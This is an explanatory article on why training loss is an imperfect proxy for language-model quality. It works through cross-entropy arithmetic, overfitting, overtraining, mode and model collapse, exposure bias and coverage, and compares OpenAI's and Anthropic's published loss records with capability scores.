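# Why training loss is a poor proxy for model quality: overtraining, overfitting and mode collapse in large language models

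## What training loss measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) so that the pieces that really came next get higher probabilities. The training loss tracks this during training, and a lower loss means that the model gave more probability to the training text. People who use language models want correct answers, working code and readable prose. Loss is much easier to measure at every step of training than usefulness, so it matters in practice whether a lower loss means better answers, code and prose.

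### From probabilities to a single number

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. It is 0.82 if that word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

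The cross-entropy loss of a whole text is the average of these values. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second token after the first, and so on:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The loss is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. Cross-entropy generally compares two probability distributions, but here the "correct" distribution assigns 1 to the token that came next and 0 to all the others, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to that token. For example, in "The room wasn't just big it was enormous", a sentence Jurafsky and Martin use elsewhere, a model that gives "enormous" a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20 nats at that word, whether the remaining 0.7 went to plausible words such as "huge" and "gigantic" or to an implausible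 one such as "Tuesday".

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1,000, so perplexity is loosely the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. Some authors report "log-perplexity", which is the loss itself. OpenAI did so in November 2026 when it published a loss record for its models. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figure measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

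Suppose a text consists of four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303, which add up to 4.605 nats. The mean loss is 1.151 nats per token, and the perplexity is e^1.151, or 3.16. The probability of the whole text is the product of the four probabilities, 0.01, and −ln 0.01 is also 4.605.

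Suppose a different tokenizer splits the last token in two, and the model gives the halves probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is still 0.1, so the probability of the whole text is unchanged. The loss per token still falls, because the same total loss is now averaged over five tokens instead of four.

| | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss (nats) | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.151 | 0.921 |
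| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Bits per byte | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For this reason Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. The usual way round the problem is in the table's last row. Bits per byte takes the total loss, converts it from nats to bits, and divides by the length of the text in bytes, B, which no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = (n × L) / (B × ln 2)

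Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer, although researchers often call it tokenizer-independent. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) express it as tokens per byte times loss per token and calculate it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token, since the probability is spread over more tokens, and lowers the number of tokens per byte, since the tokens are longer. The two effects do not cancel, so on English web text the untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. On a multiple-choice test, the same kind of model picked the right option 22.95% of the time at every vocabulary size, but its bits per byte on the correct option's letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. Bits per byte corrects the arithmetic in the example above, but a small difference between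 two models with different tokenizers may still come from the tokenizers.

### Training text, unseen text and tasks

At each step of training, the computer calculates the model's loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. Training loss is the batch loss recorded at each step. Held-out loss, also called validation loss, is the same calculation on text that the developers kept out of training. Downstream performance instead measures how well the finished model does at tasks such as writing code or answering questions. One widely used test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

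When each text appears only once in pre-training, training loss is barely lower than held-out loss, because the loss on each batch is calculated before that batch has affected the weights. The batch is as new to the model as held-out text. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, states formally that if the examples are independent of the current weights, the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the process that generates the text, which held-out loss also estimates. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already made the practical point that the average training loss over the last few batches is approximately the test loss. The average must be limited to recent batches because the weights keep changing, and earlier losses were calculated with older weights.

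The argument holds only if the held-out text comes from the same mixture of sources as the training text and the model sees each passage only once. Web pages are often copied, so a single pass through a corpus can still contain the same paragraph many times unless developers remove the duplicates. Jurafsky and Martin list deduplication among the standard filters.

In a second epoch, or complete pass through the data, the weights are no longer independent of the text used to calculate the loss, because they have already been trained on it. Aitchison describes the limiting case, in which a model fits a finite set of examples perfectly by putting all its probability on the token that followed each one. Its training loss is zero, and it has no uncertainty even where the language allows several continuations. Real models move toward this limit gradually. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*,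 Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models repeatedly on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while training loss kept falling. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained for four epochs without harm, and held-out loss was still falling at the end.

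### The stages of training, and what decoding adds

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, minimises cross-entropy on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Everything after it is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and also minimises cross-entropy, but on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. This stage does not minimise cross-entropy, because the model has no reference text whose next token it must match, so the model can become more useful without predicting ordinary web text any better. Raschka describes pre-training as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

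A finished model outputs only probabilities, and decoding turns them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so "So long and thanks for" always continues with "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about 8 times in 100. A setting called temperature allows behavior between these two by dividing the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy text is generic and often repetitive, while plain sampling picks odd, improbable tokens often enough to produce strange sentences.

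A model with fixed weights has one cross-entropy loss on a given text, but it can produce dull prose or nonsense depending on a decoding setting chosen after training. The loss also doesn't measure how well the model recovers from its own mistakes. In cross-entropy training, the model always gets the correct preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake stays in the context and later tokens build on it.

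### Overfitting, overtraining and mode collapse

Overfitting means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to other text. It shows up as training loss falling while held-out loss rises, as in the later epochs of Yang and colleagues' runs.

Overtraining, which is different from overfitting, means pre-training a model on far more text than the most efficient ratio of text to model size. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the 2022 study that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers deliberately exceed that ratio because smaller models cost less to run. Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Heavy overtraining is no longer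 unusual. Huang and colleagues examined 257 base models, meaning models before post-training, and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among those of 1 to 10 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) presents overtraining as an advantage when the model will make many attempts at each problem.

Overtraining does not always harm a model, and with enough fresh text its training and held-out losses both keep falling. Catastrophic overtraining shows up only afterwards, when fine-tuning or some other change to the weights leaves the model worse than if pre-training had stopped sooner. A model can also overfit without being overtrained. A billion-parameter model that makes twenty passes over 500 million tokens has processed only 10 tokens per parameter, half the Chinchilla ratio, but Yang and colleagues' small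 runs suggest its held-out loss could well be rising by then.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's output. For example, a model asked a hundred times to name a cat might give the same name ninety times. Each answer is still good on its own. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode collapse as a side effect of post-training, in which models come to favour a narrow set of responses over the broader space of plausible ones. It doesn't require repeated pre-training text or a particular ratio of tokens to parameters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the collapse through successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, and finds that the stage with the largest drop in diversity depends on the data used. A low temperature also narrows the output, but raising the temperature reverses that. In mode collapse the model's own probabilities have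 narrowed, and *Forty Shades of Blue* treats changes to decoding as only a partial remedy.

Mode collapse is sometimes confused with "model collapse", the decline of successive models that each train on text generated by earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define an early form, in which rare events start to disappear from the models' output, and a late form, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They fine-tuned a small model on encyclopedia text, had it generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the real text, though only slightly when each generation kept a random tenth of the original data.

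Mode collapse and model collapse both reduce variety, but mode collapse can happen in a single model whose developers never used another model's output. Later work has also made model collapse look less inevitable than the 2024 paper suggested. *Position* (2025) calculates that, for the simplest theoretical case, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to dataset size, which would put total collapse very far off. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) links collapse to unstable sources feeding into a model's training data, and describes a model that trains only on synthetic text and does not collapse.

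### Two gaps

Two gaps separate training loss from model quality. The first is the difference between training loss and held-out loss, which is near zero while the training text is new to the model and grows as the data are repeated. Anyone with unseen text from the same sources can measure it.

The other gap is between held-out loss and useful behaviour. Measuring it requires tasks or human readers, however much unseen text is available. The evidence on its size is mixed. Raschka notes that OpenAI's loss figures still correlate well with perceived real-world performance. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions until its training loss approached zero. Its held-out loss rose substantially, a clear case of overfitting by the usual definition, yet its accuracy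 on reasoning problems improved throughout.

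## What the mathematics of cross-entropy promises and leaves out

There is a good theoretical reason to expect more from a model with a lower held-out loss. Averaged over everything a source of text might produce, the loss is the sum of two quantities. The entropy of the text is the part that remains even for someone who knows the true probability of every next token, because language usually allows several continuations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model is the extra loss that comes from wrong probabilities. If p is the true probability of a token in its context and q is the probability the model gives it, then at each position, summing over the vocabulary:

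−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

expected loss = entropy + KL divergence

Suppose a sentence has two possible next words, and writers choose each half the time. The entropy is 0.693 nats. A model that gives the words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.916 nats, and the difference of 0.223 is its KL divergence. No model can have an expected loss below 0.693, and only a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 reaches it.

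For real text too, cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model, plus the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves this identity for whole texts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore produce every possible document exactly as often as its source does.

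Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so a developer who measures a loss of 2 nats can't tell how much of it a better model could remove. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and taking the constant that the curve approaches. The rest of the loss approximates the KL divergence. Comparing two models doesn't require knowing the entropy, because it is the same for both when they use the same text and tokenizer. The difference between their expected losses therefore equals the difference between their KL divergences.

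Cagnetta and colleagues also give a reason to think that a falling loss reflects real learning. The next token becomes more predictable with more of the preceding text, but a model needs a lot of data to learn the weak statistical links between distant tokens. The team measured how quickly those links fade with distance and how quickly the entropy falls with longer context, in a set of simple stories and in Wikipedia articles. From these two measurements alone, they predicted how fast the loss of small models would fall with more training data, and the predictions matched well. On this account, the loss falls mainly because the model uses longer stretches of context, which it also needs to do to answer people's questions.

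However, the guarantee of a perfect copy applies only when the KL divergence is zero. Above zero, two models can have the same loss but make different errors.

### One decisive token in a thousand

Two models might give identical probabilities to 999 tokens of a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem and differ only on a plus or minus sign that decides whether the answer is right. One model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their mean losses differ by ln(0.9/0.3)/1,000, or 0.0011 nats, but if nothing else goes wrong, their success rates are 90% and 30%.

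Raising the probability of every token in the solution from 0.900 to 0.901 would lower the loss by the same 0.0011 nats. Either change makes that exact text three times as probable, which is all the loss measures. But if most of the tokens only affect wording, raising all their probabilities slightly hardly changes how often the model gets the answer right.

Real text is uneven in a similar way. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokens as nearly determined by the preceding text, but a few "pivotal" tokens occur where the text could go several ways. A mean over all tokens gives a pivotal token the same weight as a token that completes a common word.

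Tokens outside the answer can also affect what the model learns. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) compares training on every token with training on the answer alone, using an artificial task in which the context determines the next token at all but three positions. Training on every token led to lower accuracy on questions unlike the training examples, with every random seed. This is only one task, but the result suggests that learning to predict the rest of the text well can make the model's answers less accurate.

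### Confidence and correctness

Under greedy decoding, a model's accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, while its loss depends on how high the probability of the correct option is. Suppose two models face the same four questions, each with two possible answers. The first assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all four right, with an average loss of 0.67 nats. The second assigns the correct answer 0.99 on three questions and 0.4 on the fourth, so it gets three right, but its average loss is lower, at 0.24 nats.

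Whether the model with the lower loss is the worse one here depends on the decoding method. If the models sample their answers instead of always giving the most probable one, the less confident model is right 51% of the time and the more confident one 84%, so the more confident model is better. Greater confidence can also raise the loss. If the more confident model had given the correct answer to the fourth question a probability of 0.01, its loss would have been 1.16.

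Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out this trade-off for two-way questions. They simplify by assuming that a model is equally confident in all its answers. If a is its accuracy and c is the probability it puts on whichever answer it chooses, then:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to four imaginary models, with the lowest loss at the top.

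| Accuracy | Probability on the chosen answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Someone choosing by loss would pass over the most accurate model. At a confidence of 0.99, a model must be more than 89.3% accurate to have a lower loss than the model in the top row, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches certainty. An underconfident model can also lower its loss just by becoming more confident, even while its accuracy drops from 80% to 75%.

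Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind also prove that a model can fail at a task while its loss on that task is almost zero. The proof applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, with most position encodings in common use. It assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on the model's output probabilities, which keeps the loss on each token finite.

Their example is a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol. Suppose it copies a string of 1,000 zeros correctly, giving each zero a probability of 0.999. Its loss is 0.001 nats per token. Now change the last zero to a one. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that when two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, such a model's output probabilities are almost the same for both. If the strings are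 long enough for the theorem to apply, the model outputs 1,000 zeros again, and the copy is wrong. If it gave the correct last digit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is 6.9 nats, but the mean over the string is still only 0.008. As the strings get longer, the mean loss on the failed copy approaches the mean loss on the successful one.

If a model copies the original string with complete certainty, the training signal on the string it gets wrong also shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. Further training on long strings that the model gets wrong would then do little to correct its errors.

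Veličković and colleagues tested the argument on a small transformer they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. As the strings grew longer, both models' probability of copying the altered string correctly collapsed, while the two losses moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. With random sampling, the argument still holds if the model is confident enough to copy the whole original string reliably. Otherwise, either the model fails on both strings or the theory makes no prediction.

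A developer who chooses between checkpoints by their average loss on long documents may therefore not notice that one of them gets a crucial detail wrong. The paper offers no replacement for average loss when nobody can measure accuracy directly.

### Good predictions and poor samples

A model can also have an excellent loss and produce mostly rubbish. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a very good model and a source of pure noise, and build a mixture that uses the good model 1% of the time and the noise 99% of the time. The mixture gives any real document at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it:

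−ln(0.01 × good + 0.99 × noise) ≤ −ln(good) + ln 100

Replacing 99 in 100 of a model's samples with noise raises its loss on a whole document by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. Theis and colleagues were writing about images, where the losses of different models on one small picture can differ by thousands of nats.

The same thing can happen in a language model, which predicts one token at a time. Suppose the noise spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the good model gives the first token of a real document a probability of 0.1. That token is 10,000 times as probable under the good model as under the noise. The odds that the text came from the good model start at 1 to 99, and after one token they are about 100 to 1. From then on the mixture predicts almost as well as the good model,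 so nearly all the extra loss falls on the first token. But a sample generated without a prompt usually begins with noise, and each token of noise makes more noise more likely.

Theis and colleagues point out that this is less damaging than it looks, because in most applications the model first receives some real input, such as a damaged image to repair, which is enough to make the good component dominate. The same applies to a chatbot, which nearly always starts from a person's question. They also cite an earlier study in which models with better likelihoods produced image patches that people more often took for real ones, though the patches were small and all the models had been trained to maximise likelihood.

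Conversely, a program that repeats stored training examples at random produces perfect samples but has a terrible loss on unseen text. If the stored examples replace the noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real and the loss again rises by no more than 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that sample quality and likelihood are largely independent, and that developers should test a model on its intended application.

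Training loss is a poor proxy for quality partly because of the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. The loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to something that occurs, but rises only slightly when the model gives a little probability to things that never occur. When Theis and colleagues minimised this divergence to fit a single bell curve to data in separate clusters, the resulting broad curve covered every cluster and much of the empty space between them.

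Small probabilities of error add up over a long text. Suppose a model is perfect except that it puts 2% of its probability on nonsense tokens at every position. Its loss is only 0.02 nats per token above the minimum, but a 200-token answer has just under a 2% chance of containing no nonsense (0.98^200). Decoding methods that cut off improbable tokens can remove most of this nonsense.

### Predicting from the model's own output

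Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own output. *SOAR* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Their partial remedy, scheduled sampling, occasionally replaces a correct token in the training text with one the model predicted, so that the model also trains on some of its own mistakes.

*DistillLens* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect, based on work by Arora and colleagues. The researcher lets a model write freely and adds up how far its predictions depart from those of a stronger reference model, then subtracts the error expected over the same length if the preceding text had contained none of the model's own mistakes. The remainder, expressed as a percentage, is the damage done by the model's own output.

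Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters for text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work linking it to made-up content in machine translation, but also a 2019 paper by Schmidt that questions how large the effect is in open-ended writing. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality when a model generates audio from its own output, but notes evidence that exposure bias may have little effect on language models.

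The clearest evidence that the effect can be large in language models comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

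Part of this is compounding. If a model is right at each step with probability p and cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing t steps correctly is p to the power of t. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was flawless, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

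Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from what the models learned to do. A page of sums with many mistakes probably has more mistakes further down, so a model that predicts text well should continue such a page with more mistakes, and a lower loss would not fix this. Some other kinds of training seem to fix it. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, and these models work through each turn without looking back at their earlier answers.

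Because errors compound, a small drop in loss can also accompany a large improvement. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without an error from about 69 to about 693. If the model's probabilities match its accuracy, the loss per step falls by only 0.009 nats.

### Keeping good answers within reach

Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, a method called best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning also relies on sampling, since it can only reward good answers that the model sometimes produces. Both methods can work when a good answer isn't the most probable one, but it must be probable enough to appear among the attempts. Fifty attempts have a 64% chance of including an answer whose probability is 1 in 50, but only a 1% chance if its probability is 1 in 5,000.

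Chen and colleagues turn this into a measure called the coverage profile. For a prompt x, let y be an answer drawn from the distribution the model learns from, p(y|x) its probability in that distribution, and q(y|x) its probability under the model. Then:

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) is at least N

Coverage here is the share of answers to which the model assigns a probability at least M times too low, so despite the name, a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that if this share is small, best-of-N sampling comes close to the success rate of the reference answers, provided that N is somewhat larger than M. They also prove that if the share is large, best-of-N falls short on at least one task.

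The KL divergence is the mean of ln(p/q) over the same answers, while coverage depends on how many answers have a very high value of this logarithm. Suppose every problem in a set has one correct answer, and the training text always gives it. Model A gives each correct answer a probability of one third. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 90% of the problems and 1 in 1,000 on the rest.

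| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer (nats) | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Cov₁₀ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Solved in one attempt | 33% | 90% |
| Solved in ten attempts | 98% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with one attempt. With six or more attempts, Model A solves more problems, assuming there is a way to identify a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues produced this kind of divergence while training small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had several valid routes, but the training data showed only one, chosen by one rule in 90% of the graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could not tell from the prompt which rule applied. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved only until about midway, then worsened as the model fit the common kind of route more closely at the expense of the rarer one. Every batch contained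 fresh examples, so overfitting cannot explain the decline in coverage.

With only a few attempts allowed, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well, but coverage predicted it better with many attempts. Chen and colleagues also tested choosing checkpoints by tournament. Each checkpoint is compared with every other by counting the held-out answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability, and the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest is selected. For many attempts, this method found a better checkpoint than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

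The paper is far from a simple case against cross-entropy, though. A low enough KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

Here KL is the divergence for the whole answer, which tends to grow with the answer's length and so weakens the guarantee. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token has a divergence of 10 nats on a 1,000-token answer, and the formula gives no useful bound until N reaches about 60,000. But the paper's main theorem shows that next-token training usually achieves better coverage than this formula guarantees. Each training answer that a model makes N times too improbable adds about ln N to its loss, so the model that fits the training data best cannot have many such answers. In a second graph experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage stayed about the same.

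A high loss can make a model look worse than it is. In an extreme case, a rare answer never appears in the training data, and the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is then infinite, even though the model is missing only that one answer.

These theorems assume that the model can represent the true distribution and that prompts come from the same mixture before and after post-training. The training text must also contain good answers. Chen and colleagues leave open exactly how much coverage reinforcement learning needs. Outside their graph task, other researchers have seen pass@k fall during fine-tuning, which is evidence that the problem is real.

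### A perfect copy of imperfect text

Even a model with a KL divergence of zero would repeat people's mistakes, because it would match the text they wrote. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a certain question get it right and 30% make the same mistake. The lowest possible expected loss on that answer is 0.61 nats, which a model reaches by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the mistake 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 is far more useful, but its expected loss is higher, at 1.39 nats.

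Greedy decoding would fix this case, since the correct answer is still the more probable one, but it would not help where most writers are wrong. Context helps somewhat, because a perfect copy would imitate the kind of text it is continuing, and a careful textbook has fewer errors than a careless forum post. But the loss has no term for truth, so any preference for correct answers has to come from the choice of training text or from post-training.

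These examples show that a model can have a low loss and still give poor answers, but not how often this happens in real models or how large the effect is when it does. Nobody builds a language model by mixing in 99% noise, Chen and colleagues designed their first graph task so that two rules would conflict, and the copying theorem proves that failing strings exist without counting them.

Veličković and colleagues compared loss with accuracy across the checkpoints of one small model. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths as in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so checkpoints with a lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate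 checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Transformers are known to generalise badly to longer inputs on this task, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

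## Comparisons of existing models: does lower loss go with better performance?

The strongest evidence that language models with lower held-out loss are better comes from the companies that build the largest models. AI companies rarely publish their held-out losses, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released records going back more than three years. In both records, newer models tend to have lower loss, and the models with the lowest loss are far better at mathematics, programming and reasoning than the early ones.

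### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI measured its base models on code from its own private codebase. It had already used such code to evaluate GPT-4.5 because, according to Weights & Biases, which sells tools to machine-learning developers, the huge amounts of web text used to train models often include questions from public tests, or close variants, so a higher score may only reflect memorization. OpenAI deliberately keeps the private code out of training.

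On this code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026 reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

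In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that this number is a good measure of general progress because predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A program can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, and later recover the text with the same model. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 nats is 1.43 bits per token and Astra's 0.761 nats is 1.10, so if both models used the same tokenizer, Astra could compress the code into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could. Pachocki attributes a model's intelligence mostly to training a good compressor on a very large body of text, and says the methods developers apply afterwards mostly harness it. This is somewhat intuitive, because anyone trying to predict the next line of an unfamiliar program will do better after working out what the program is for.

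Pachocki also links particular losses to particular abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes this reply but still describes the loss as a good candidate for one measure of progress among several.

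Progress on this measure sped up sharply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models, including an unreleased one that the fit leaves out. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year from February 2026. A fall of 0.1 nats would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

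Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared them with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the original index by combining the results of many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The table lists the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 reports both a loss and a capability score.

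| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

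The ten models form 45 pairs. In the three pairs made up of Sonnets, the losses are equal to three decimal places. In 41 of the other 42 pairs, the model with the lower loss also has the higher score. In the remaining pair, the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A loss of 0.237 for a Claude model and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra does not mean that the Claude model predicts three times as well.

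Loss also seems to be a better guide to a model's ability than the amount of computation used to train it, which people have often used to judge models from outside. Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for so much of the progress that total training computation reflects ability much less well than loss does. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

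### Equal loss, very different ability

Models with the same loss can differ in capability. The last of the three Sonnets scores 10.5 points above the first at the same loss, and the gap is larger for OpenAI's models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores come from Kaplan's post and use Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI's own figures differ slightly but lead to the same conclusion.

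| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o by Anthropic's calculation and 18 points higher by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's 90% intervals, 124 to 131 for GPT-4o and 145 to 149 for o3, don't overlap, so uncertainty in the scores can't explain the gap.

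The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI measures the loss on the base model, before that stage begins, so the figure can't reflect what the model learns during it. Measuring the loss later might not help, because reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict ordinary text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has also said that writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

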